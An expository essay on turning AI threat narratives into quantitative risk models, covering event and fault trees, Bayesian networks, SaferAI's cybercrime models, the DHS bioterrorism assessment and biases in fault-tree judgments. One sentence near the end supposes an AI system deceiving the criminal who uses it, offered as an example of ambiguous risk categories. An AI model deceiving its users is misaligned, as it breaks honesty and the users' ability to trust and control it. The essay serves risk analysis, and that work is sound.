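# What is lost when qualitative AI threat narratives become quantitative risk models

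## Threat narratives, risk models and the steps between them

A threat narrative is a causal story, told in words, of how an AI system could lead to serious harm. A quantitative risk model is a set of events and quantities, with rules for combining them, that yields a probability or an expected harm. AI researchers, developers and regulators increasingly want to turn threat narratives into models that produce a figure, such as the chance of a catastrophe within ten years. The methods come from engineering, where analysts of missiles and nuclear reactors developed them from the 1960s on. Their use on AI is recent and unsettled.

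*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, devotes an appendix to two well-known narratives. In *The Production Web*, automated companies that trade mostly with each other gradually escape human control. *AI 2027* follows a race between AI developers, almost month by month, until no one can oversee the systems they build.

A much smaller story has the same elements. A criminal gang has failed to break into banks and turns to hospitals, which it expects to pay quickly because patients are at risk. It uses an AI model to write emails that seem to come from colleagues. A nurse at the end of a night shift opens one. Malicious software spreads through the network without setting off an alarm, the backups are useless, and the hospital loses its patient records.

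This narrative has actors, a motive, an order of events and, at most steps, some reason why one thing led to the next. A risk model of the same attack would include only an email that someone opens or ignores, software that escapes detection or does not, backups that work or fail, a probability for each, and a measure of the harm at the end. What *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls a well-formed scenario falls between the two. It specifies the initiating threat, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. The gang's motive could enter such a scenario only as a precondition, and the nurse's tiredness might not enter at all.

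### What "risk" means

The usual reference point for the word is a definition by two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? An answer to all three is a triplet (s, p, x), with s for the scenario, p for its probability and x for the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

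R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They call what remains without the probabilities a hazard, meaning a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*. By this standard, a threat narrative supplies one row of the table with the probability column blank.

The rows are also coarser than the stories. In Kaplan and Garrick's account, an entry such as "pipe break" stands for a whole category of breaks of different sizes. Paté-Cornell (2025) explains in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that if analysts kept adding detail, the number of scenarios would become unmanageable, perhaps with no gain in information. An analyst who writes "phishing attack on a hospital" therefore drops the nurse and the night shift before choosing any numbers. Because no list is complete, Kaplan and Garrick also proposed a row labelled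 "other", with its own probability, for scenarios that nobody has thought of.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence, and preferred to say probability *and* consequence. A one-in-a-hundred chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, yet few people would treat them alike. Paté-Cornell makes the related point that an expected value may serve someone who cares about average losses but not someone who gives more weight to the extremes, as most people who worry about catastrophe presumably do. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. If the analysts are also unsure of the probabilities, the single curve becomes a family of curves. Analysts can always reduce the family to one number, Kaplan and Garrick wrote,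 but only "at the cost of a great loss of information". Some of the information lost between a story and a headline figure is therefore lost after the risk has been quantified, when the curves are reduced to a single number.

Two figures that are both called "risk" may not measure the same thing. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI systems, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64, and one factor multiplied into that score is how hard the hazard is to detect.

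Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. Someone who is as sure of an event as of drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 gives it a probability of 0.632. Nobody can rerun an AI catastrophe and count the outcomes, so AI risk models depend heavily on degrees of belief. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected severity estimates from 272 experts, notes that its values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Kaplan and Garrick did not consider reliance on belief a defect, because they held that two rational people with the same evidence should reach the same figure. AI risk modeling is some way from that ideal. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that experts contest both the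 shape of the catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters.

A modeller has to decide at the outset which event a probability refers to, a choice that a storyteller never has to make. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts "this interaction causes harm" with "some interaction causes harm during the year". If each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of harming the user, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such harm over a million conversations is about 63 per cent.

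### The tools

The hospital attack is enough to illustrate the main tools. All its figures are invented.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B|A). If the chance that someone opens the email (A) is 0.2, and the chance that the software then escapes detection (B) is 0.5, the chance of both is P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The 0.5 applies only when someone has opened the email.

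A probability tree, or event tree, starts with one event and branches at each later step, with a probability on each branch. The email arrives, and someone opens it (0.2) or nobody does (0.8). If someone opens it, the software either escapes detection (0.5) or is caught. If it isn't caught, the backups either fail (0.3) or hold. Multiplying the probabilities along the worst path gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, a three per cent chance that the hospital loses its records.

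A fault tree runs the other way, from a failure back to its causes, which are joined by AND and OR gates. The hospital loses its records if the gang locks the network AND the backups fail. The gang locks the network if its email works OR if it buys a stolen password. If the email and the password have independent chances of 0.1 and 0.05, the OR gate gives a 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 0.145 chance that the network is locked. The AND gate multiplies this by the 0.3 chance that the backups fail, which gives about 0.04. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, and the American reactor safety study of 1975 was the first to apply it on a large scale.

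A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. For example, "skilled gang" might point to both "someone opens the email" and "software escapes detection". If half of all gangs are skilled, and staff open a skilled gang's email with probability 0.4 and an unskilled gang's with probability 0.1, then learning that someone opened the email raises the probability that the gang is skilled from 0.5 to 0.8. That in turn raises the probability that its software escapes detection.

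Monte Carlo simulation draws the uncertain inputs at random many times to show how much the output varies. Suppose the chance that someone opens the email could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35, and the other two figures in the probability tree stay fixed. The chance of lost records then ranges from about 0.008 to about 0.05, on either side of the earlier value of 0.03.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot help a gang break into a hospital because the model failed a set of test tasks and the real job is harder than the tests. Touzet and colleagues stress that a safety case is built on the minimum evidence needed to make its claim credible, whereas a risk model is meant to map the ways in which harm could come about. A risk model can supply evidence for a safety case.

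### Why anyone wants numbers

AI developers mostly govern their models by capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises extra precautions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such rules. In its example for cyber offence, the unacceptable level is a model that can carry out the kind of attacks associated with nation-states, on its own and at a cost no higher than that of human specialists. This describes what a model can do, but not how many people would use it that way, against which targets, or with how much damage. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, and add that a threshold cannot show whether a proposed precaution is proportionate to the threat.

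The second motive is to compare options. Suppose the hospital can afford one improvement. Staff training would halve the chance that someone opens the email, from 0.2 to 0.1. Better backups would cut their chance of failing from 0.3 to 0.1. Both sound worthwhile, and a verbal description can't show which is better. In the probability tree, training lowers the chance of lost records from 0.03 to 0.015, while better backups lower it to 0.01. An AI developer faces the same kind of choice, such as between a stricter filter on its model's answers and a slower release. Paté-Cornell adds that qualitative judgments tend to mix facts with the fears and wishes of the people making them, and that they generally leave out dependence between events. Her example is the "perfect storm" off New England, in which three storms converged and did far more damage than they would have in sequence.

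Touzet and colleagues argue for quantification but do not claim that it is more accurate than the alternatives. They warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when the numbers look precise. Jackson and colleagues observe that building a model is useful even before it is fully quantified, because the work exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks in the attack. If they are right, some of the benefit credited to the numbers comes from laying out the model's structure.

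### What the rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, undertake to develop scenarios for each systemic risk (Measure 2.2), model the risk based on those scenarios with "at least state-of-the-art" methods (Measure 3.3), and estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).

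Even so, the Code does not mandate quantitative modelling. Measure 3.4 accepts a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical". Measure 4.1, on whether a risk is acceptable, requires developers to define their risk tiers by capability but only permits them to use risk estimates as well. The Code also does not define the state of the art, and according to Jackson and colleagues, there is currently no consensus on what it is.

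California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, is looser still. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the country's first legislation on frontier AI safety. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the severity of a catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. It describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, along with summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They don't have to state a probability or use a particular method, so a company could satisfy either text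 without quantifying a threat narrative.

### From story to figure

Analysts who do make the conversion go through roughly the same stages, whatever tool they prefer.

1. They select scenarios. Out of all the stories that people tell or could tell, they decide which to model and which to lump together.
2. They draw the structure, a tree or a network, and so settle which events count as steps and which steps depend on which.
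3. They judge the inputs. Each step gets a probability or a range, from test results, past incidents or the opinions of experts.
4. They combine the inputs, by multiplication or by simulation.
5. They report the result, as a single figure, a range, a curve or a word such as "moderate".

SaferAI, a research non-profit, goes through all five steps in its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In practice, analysts also return to earlier steps, but Jackson and colleagues note that choices about structure are hard to revisit later.

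Some gaps in a finished model come from the conversion, and others were already in the story. The hospital tree has one of each. In the story, the gang went after hospitals because banks had defeated it and it expected hospitals to pay. The conversion dropped this motive, which matters because a gang with that motive would move on to other victims if hospitals stopped paying. The hospital's three per cent would fall while the harm went elsewhere. The other gap is that the 0.5 chance of escaping detection has no basis. The story didn't describe the hospital's defences either. It has only the phrase "without setting off an alarm", which a reader can pass over without noticing that it lacks the detail an analyst needs to estimate the probability.

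So the test at each stage is whether the conversion lost the missing information or the story never contained it. Much of it was probably never there. Jackson and colleagues report that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative and typically conveys uncertainty through discussion or several alternative scenarios, without explicit probabilities. But some information is lost in conversion, and some of those losses are avoidable. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a method in which assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands and record their key assumptions, their rationale and the quality of their evidence alongside it. Such a log could preserve the gang's motive, even though the motive isn't used in the calculation.

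## Turning a causal story into a diagram

Once analysts have chosen a story, they draw it as a diagram. The hospital tree has three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, about the email, the software and the backups. Analysts have to put an attack in this form before they can assign probabilities to it, and some of what happens in real attacks doesn't fit.

Recovery from backups, for instance, is seldom a complete success or a complete failure. The hospital might recover everything up to the previous Tuesday, or everything except the X-rays, but with only two branches in the tree, an analyst has to count either result as a success or a failure. The analyst can add a third branch for partial recovery, but it needs its own probability and measure of harm.

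A gang also seldom sends just one email. If it writes to ten members of staff and each opens the email with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If the analyst writes 0.89 on the first branch and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, the chance of lost records rises from 3 per cent to about 13. The tree then accounts for the number of attempts, but not for the possibility that the third recipient phones the IT department and puts everyone else on guard.

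The order of events can change too. In the tree, catching the software ends the attack harmlessly. But if the gang has already ruined the backups, the hospital has no spare copy when the gang comes back.

Attackers also change their methods. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes Cl0p, a ransomware group known for both locking and stealing its victims' data that now increasingly just steals it. Good backups protect a hospital against locked data but not against stolen data. In the hospital tree, the story ends if the backups work, so the tree would be wrong for a gang that had made this switch, and adjusting its three probabilities could not fix it.

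### A scheduling agent that people come to trust

Feedback is easier to overlook, because every branch of the tree can look right on its own. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to schedule operations, and staff check its bookings. At first the agent gets 10 per cent of bookings wrong and staff catch 90 per cent of the errors, so 1 per cent of all bookings contain an unnoticed error. A year later a better version gets only 4 per cent wrong. Staff have noticed the improvement and check less carefully, so they catch only half of the errors, and 2 per cent of all bookings now contain an unnoticed error.

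| | Bookings with an error | Share of errors caught | Errors staff see | Errors nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| A year later | 4% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| A year later, in a tree with detection fixed at 90% | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

Undetected errors have doubled, but an analyst who updates the error rate and leaves the detection rate at 90 per cent will report that they have fallen by more than half. The reported figure will be a fifth of the true number.

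An event tree can have 50 per cent on that branch, but the analyst has no obvious reason to change the probability there. One branch seems to be about the software and the other about the staff, and the new version's test results bear only on the software. The staff's behaviour is understandable too. They used to see nine errors in every hundred bookings and now see two, so the agent appears to them to have improved more than it has. Part of that apparent improvement comes from their own laxer checking, and it gives them a reason to check even less.

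That is a loop, and a standard Bayesian network can't contain one because its arrows can't lead back to where they started. Jackson and colleagues list this as one of the limits of such networks for modelling systems whose parts keep reacting to each other. The analyst can avoid the loop by drawing a copy of the network for each month, so that trust in March depends on the errors that staff caught in February. But the analyst then needs to know how fast trust grows when errors become rare and how much checking drops as trust grows, and the clinic has probably measured neither.

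### How SaferAI built nine models of cybercrime

SaferAI's models of AI-aided cybercrime are among the most fully developed public models of AI risk, and the modellers explain most of their choices. They follow the usual order of choosing scenarios, drawing the structure, judging the inputs and combining them, but they split the judging into three steps, which makes six in total. In those three steps, they estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of what an AI system can do, and estimate how much AI at each level of ability would change the inputs.

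They defined a scenario by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, count 560 possible combinations in their example. The modellers favoured attacks with a history, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a difference. That left nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. (What such a list misses is a problem of its own.)

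In each model, four factors multiply to give the expected loss in a year:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 3 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage. The expected loss is $30 million a year.

Most of the story goes into the probability of success. The modellers divided this part into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. They had considered drawing a detailed attack tree for one typical network, but decided against it because no single network is typical, data at that level are sparse, and experts would have had to supply too many probabilities.

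A tactic became a stage only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Every stage is a yes-or-no event, and the attacker must succeed at all of them. The companion paper adds that modellers should avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path, and should leave out "nice to haves", steps that help an attack but aren't necessary. These two rules reduce the story to nearly a single line of stages. Within a stage, modellers sometimes allow for alternatives, using an OR gate if the attacker can try several methods or a "CHOICE" gate if picking one method rules out the others. But an attacker who gets stuck halfway and settles for a lesser aim still counts as a failure.

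Some details that seem to be missing from the diagram are included in other estimates. Preparation is often given a success rate of 100 per cent, on the reasoning that a gang that couldn't prepare would never have launched the attack. The model therefore counts failed preparation as fewer attempts, and good preparation as a higher chance of success at later stages. If attackers use the same tactic several times, the experts give one probability that covers all the uses. This keeps the diagram small but makes the probability hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues admit that an expert has to imagine how often the tactic will recur and how much easier it becomes after the first time, then combine these into one figure.

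The models also leave out partial success and non-financial harm entirely. Each stage either succeeds or fails, which Murray and colleagues call a strong assumption. An intruder who gets in but leaves traces has succeeded at that stage, and the traces have no effect on the next. The modellers chose dollars as a common unit "for simplicity", while noting that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, including death, especially when the target is critical infrastructure, as it is in two of the nine scenarios. If a patient died because a hospital had lost her records, a model of this kind would count only the financial cost of her death.

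The models represent AI capability by performance on two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts re-estimated each input for a given level of performance on these tasks. The experts were human for one of the nine models and simulated by a language model for the rest. The number of attackers and the probability of success can therefore both rise as AI improves. However, the companion paper acknowledges that the model does not link the two, although one would expect more gangs to try an attack that works more often.

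Defenders don't react. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, which may well be true for some months after a new system appears. This justification is weaker for results about future AI systems that can solve every task in both sets, because banks and hospitals would have had time to notice such systems coming.

### Whether the previous stage is enough

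One claim in the construction deserves a closer look, because the product of the stage probabilities depends on it. For three stages A, B and C, the rule for multiplying probabilities is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The last factor is conditional on every earlier stage. Murray and colleagues start from this rule, then say that conditioning each stage on the previous one alone, which would make the last factor P(C|B), gives the same overall chance of success. Their reason is that every stage is necessary, so the attack fails if any stage fails.

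The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a burglar needs an empty house, a ladder, and someone inside to open the window. The house is empty half the time, and the ladder is always there. All three conditions are necessary, as the argument requires, but the burglary is impossible because an empty house has nobody inside. Conditioning each item on only the previous one still gives a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the ladder carries no information about whether the house is empty.

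The shortcut is safe if reaching a stage implies having passed all the earlier ones. A runner who has finished the third lap has finished the first two, so "given the third lap" already includes them. The shortcut is also safe if the earlier stages don't affect the next one once the previous result is known, but that would need a separate argument. Many attacks meet the first condition, because each stage opens the way to the next. But Murray and colleagues say that the order of stages in the formula need not match the order in which attackers carry them out, and that one stage may stand for several uses of the same tactic. Success at one stage then no longer guarantees success at the stages listed before it.

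Conditioning each step only on the one before it can produce a large error. Suppose an attack requires ten tasks, which gangs can attempt in any order, and half of all gangs are skilled. A skilled gang completes each task with probability 0.8 and an unskilled gang with probability 0.2. The chance that a random gang completes all ten is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 5.4 per cent. Conditioning only on the previous task gives 0.5 for the first task and 0.68 for each of the other nine, or about 1.6 per cent for all ten. This figure is too low because a gang that has completed its first nine tasks is almost certainly skilled, but the calculation ignores eight of those nine successes.

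In SaferAI's models the error is probably smaller than this. Each model fixes the grade of attacker, which removes much of the variation in skill, and the test scores account for some of what the stages have in common. An expert who is told that the previous stage succeeded may also assume that all the earlier ones did. The companion paper describes the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", in the plural, so it isn't clear whether the experts thought they should assume success at only the preceding stage or at every earlier one.

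Assuming that every stage is necessary does simplify the model, but not in the way the modellers say. A full description of 14 yes-or-no stages would take 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 probabilities, one for each stage under every combination of earlier successes and failures. If a single failure ends the attack, the modellers can ignore every combination that contains a failure, and they need only 14 probabilities. Each of these must still be conditional on success at all the earlier stages. The modellers could have asked the experts for these conditional probabilities by making the question slightly longer, without requiring more answers.

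### When the attacker chooses

SaferAI's models treat attackers' choices mostly as rates, such as how many gangs there are and how many attempts they make. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment that represented these choices as branches of an event tree. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the official review, describes a tree with 17 stages, covering 28 biological agents. Twelve stages represented attackers' decisions, starting with how often to attack and what to target, and the other five represented whether the authorities detected or stopped them. Experts supplied the probabilities for every stage, including the attackers' decisions. DHS worked through the tree separately for each agent, and the largest of the resulting trees had 192,928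 scenarios.

The National Research Council published the review as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It found statistical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and a more basic problem with how the assessment represented terrorists. On the last point, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) wrote in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that experts had assessed terrorists' decisions in the way they would assess the probability of an earthquake or a reactor failure. They argued that if analysts had applied this method to the attacks of 11 September 2001, multiplying the small probabilities of that target and that weapon would have produced a number close to zero, and the risk would have looked insignificant.

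The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because someone who gave that particular plot a small probability before the event wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Many other plots were possible, and the risk from all of them together could still be large. A fixed probability is much more misleading when the defences change.

Suppose a gang attacks a hospital with probability 0.7 and a university with probability 0.3, that an attack on either succeeds half the time, and that a successful attack does the same harm at both. The chance of a successful attack is 0.5. The hospital then improves its defences, and attacks on it now succeed only one time in ten. If the gang's target probabilities stay the same, the overall chance falls to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, and the spending looks worthwhile. But if the gang notices and always attacks the university instead, the chance is still 0.5.

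The committee's remedy was to calculate the adversary's choice. Its draft report said that the probability of an adversary taking a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It suggested three kinds of model. A decision model represents the terrorists' and the government's main moves as decisions and treats everything else as chance. In a three-level model, the government invests in defences, the attackers observe them and respond, and the government then reacts with what it has. A game-theoretic model treats the two sides as opponents whose moves have uncertain consequences. In all three, analysts enter what the attackers want, and the model returns what they would do. In the gang's case, a simple calculation shows that it would choose the university, where its chance is one in two, over the hospital, where its chance is one in ten.

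DHS (2008), in a technical reply to the draft, objected that such models assume an attacker who knows which choices will do the most harm. Even the government, after a decade of work on models of consequences, could not always predict them. A realistic model would have to use the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and nobody had those data. DHS also pointed out that the committee had criticised the assessment for being too complicated for its data while recommending a method that would need more. The gang example has the same difficulty, because a gang that hasn't heard about the hospital's new defences will carry on as before, and 0.22 is then the right answer. Where the answer falls between 0.22 and 0.5 therefore depends on what the gang knows, which an analyst is very unlikely to find out.

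DHS's second reply was that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. DHS said that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, defended this possibility at a 2007 meeting. It also polled outside specialists and reported that they considered the use of such probabilities reasonable at best and open to scientific debate at worst. A simpler analysis that DHS had run in parallel matched 75 to 80 per cent of the main model's priorities.

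This is a fair defence of the ranking. An analyst who has thought hard about what terrorists want can express her judgement as a probability, and it may be a good estimate on the day she gives it. But it won't change when the government stockpiles a vaccine or guards a building unless someone asks her again. Parnell and colleagues note that the assessment was also meant to help set priorities among countermeasures, and those priorities depend mostly on how attackers would respond.

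Scaling the results made that purpose harder to serve. DHS adjusted the figures so that the average risks of all 28 agents added up to 1. Readers could then see which agents were worse than others, but not whether the total risk was large or small. DHS answered that its customers in the White House wanted relative risk, and that it could undo the scaling at the push of a button.

### The case for leaving things out

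Eighteen years later, AI risk modellers are having much the same argument. Jackson and colleagues, who report on a workshop of 22 experts, describe most current models as snapshots of one likely attack against defenders in one assumed state. In practice, attackers and defenders adjust to each other, both during an attack that may last for weeks and from month to month as methods change. Because AI is improving so fast, they doubt that one representative attack can stand for a whole year, let alone several.

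Modellers could add steps indexed by time, or rules for how defenders respond. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible but say it would require many inputs. They also mention agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual actors and their interactions, and the simpler option of keeping models static and replacing them often. Workshop participants worried that the field has too few people even to replace static models often enough.

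The modellers reply that a simple structure at least needs fewer numbers that nobody can support. The companion paper by Murray and colleagues considers alternatives, including models that track a system as it moves from state to state. These make timing explicit, but they need many inputs that people can rarely observe. With scarce data and a horizon of one year, the modellers settled for a static network. They also say that if experts estimate very narrow steps, each may have a different mechanism in mind, and the combined answer may describe no attack that could actually happen. Jackson and colleagues add that the number of possible links between inputs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to forty-five. Several participants thought that with current data, extra detail would mostly produce a false sense of accuracy.

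This is a good argument against an elaborate simulation full of guesses, but not for ignoring a reaction that the analyst has reason to expect. Fixing detection at 90 per cent in the tree assumes that staff don't respond at all to a better scheduling agent, which is also a guess and has no more evidence behind it than the others. The analyst can fix this without a simulation. The clinic could plant deliberate errors among its bookings after the new version arrives, count how many the staff catch, and put the result on the existing branch.

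No such test exists for the gang, but the analyst can run the tree twice, once with the gang's choice fixed and once with the gang moving to the weaker target. Jackson and colleagues recommend something similar on a larger scale, using several models with different assumptions. They think agreement among the models on which measure is best may matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. In this case, the two runs might not agree on the best measure. The new defences cut the chance of a successful attack on the hospital from 0.35 to 0.07 if the gang stays, and to zero if it leaves. A government responsible for both the hospital and the university gets a large benefit if the gang stays but none if it moves to the university, and would need to see both figures to know that.

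## Missing branches and the effect of how causes are listed

A model counts only the paths that somebody included, so it can underestimate a risk even when all its input figures are correct. In the hospital's fault tree, the gang got into the network by email (0.1) or with a stolen password (0.05), and the chance of lost records came to about 4 per cent. The hospital may also have an old, unpatched remote-access server that the tree leaves out. If the gang has a 0.08 chance of getting in through it, the chance of a locked network rises from 0.145 to 1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.92), or about 0.21, and the chance of lost records rises to about 6 per cent.

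Leaving out a safeguard, unlike leaving out a route to disaster, makes the total too high. For example, if the hospital keeps a second set of backups elsewhere, and this set survives half of all attacks, a tree that omits it gives twice the true probability.

Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row makes up for missing routes only if people can judge how much probability belongs in it. Three psychologists tested whether people can do this in the 1970s, using a fault tree for a car.

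### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the experiments in 1978 and described them again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

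Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Both shortened trees kept the "all other problems" branch, and the instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

With the full tree, students attributed 39 per cent of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 per cent to other problems. Students who couldn't see those three branches should have put about 47 per cent under "other", but they put 14 per cent there. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

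| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" as it should have been | "Other" as judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; no battery, fuel or engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; no starting, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The rest of the missing probability went to the branches that were still listed. In the first short tree, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

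Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the deletions, which seems harsh. Of the 38 percentage points that should have moved to "other", the mechanics moved about 16, while students with the same tree moved 6 out of 39. Only 29 mechanics took part, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too adjusted incompletely. People estimating the risk of AI catastrophes have no experience of them comparable to the mechanics' experience in their trade.

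The experiment compared people's estimates with those of students who saw the full tree, rather than with garage records, and those students may themselves have underrated whatever the full tree left out. The task also fixed the total at 100, whereas a risk model is supposed to estimate the total. In a follow-up experiment that tested this more directly, people who saw a short tree judged the overall chance of a starting failure to be lower than people who saw the full tree did.

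### Forgetting, refiling or trusting the list

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the habit of judging an event likely if examples of it come easily to mind. The phrase "all other problems" brings up few examples.

Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that some of the students might not have forgotten anything. Some car faults fit more than one category. A corroded cable, for example, could count as a battery problem or a starting problem. When the starting branch is removed, a sensible person may count the cable as a battery problem, and the battery's share ought to rise. On this view, the "correct" 47 per cent is too high. Another explanation that doesn't involve forgetting is that readers may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

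Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and they observed separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. They found that availability was a broad problem. Ambiguous categories made it worse wherever the tree's designer couldn't remove the ambiguity, so Hirt and Castellan were partly right. Trust in the tree explained none of the shortfall.

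The categories are likely to be more ambiguous for AI than for cars. If a criminal uses an AI system that also deceives the criminal, one analyst may call the result misuse and another may call it loss of control. If a modeller omits one of those categories, some of its probability may be counted under the other and some may be lost. Readers can't tell from the finished model how much was lost.

Having people think of omitted causes before they estimate "other" is an obvious remedy, but it may not always help. *Ease of Recall* found that participants who had to come up with more reasons for failure gave a smaller share to "other" than those who had to come up with fewer. Finding many reasons was hard, and they took the difficulty as a sign that such failures were rare. This happened mainly among people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they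 recalled. Brainstorming unfamiliar routes to catastrophe might therefore improve one panel's estimate and worsen another's.

### Support theory

The fault-tree results were among the findings that led to a general theory of how people judge probabilities, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*. In ordinary probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, however anyone describes it. In support theory, people attach probabilities to *descriptions*, which the theory calls hypotheses. Each hypothesis A has a support s(A), meaning the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

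P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A₁ and A₂ are separate cases that together make up A, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

People usually think of more evidence when the parts of a hypothesis are named than when only the whole is named. "Unpacking" a hypothesis into its parts therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking its rival lowers that probability.

Suppose "the gang gets in" has a support of 3 and "the gang stays out" has 9. The judged probability of a break-in is 3/12, or 0.25. An analyst then replaces "gets in" with the email, the stolen password and the old server, each with a support of 2. The judged probability rises to 6/15, or 0.4, although nobody has learned anything new about the hospital. If the analyst also unpacks "stays out" into staff ignoring the email, software catching the intrusion and the gang choosing another victim, each with a support of 6, the judged probability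 returns to 0.25, or 6/24.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people judged the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause.

| Category | Judged whole | Judged in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% (heart disease 22, cancer 18, other 33) |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% (accident 32, homicide 10, other 11) |

The estimate for accidents alone was as high as the estimate for all unnatural causes, which include accidents. In the mortality figures that Slovic and colleagues used, accidents, homicide and suicide account for only about 8 per cent of deaths from disease and these causes combined. Splitting natural causes therefore made the estimate more accurate, but splitting unnatural causes made it less accurate. The theory predicts that a more detailed list will raise the total, but not that the higher total will be more accurate.

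The car experiment shows how large the effect can be. When every branch was listed, students attributed 53 per cent of all failures to battery, fuel and engine problems. When other branches were left out, they attributed 86 per cent to the same three. When these three were left out and had to be counted under "other", students gave that whole category 23 per cent.

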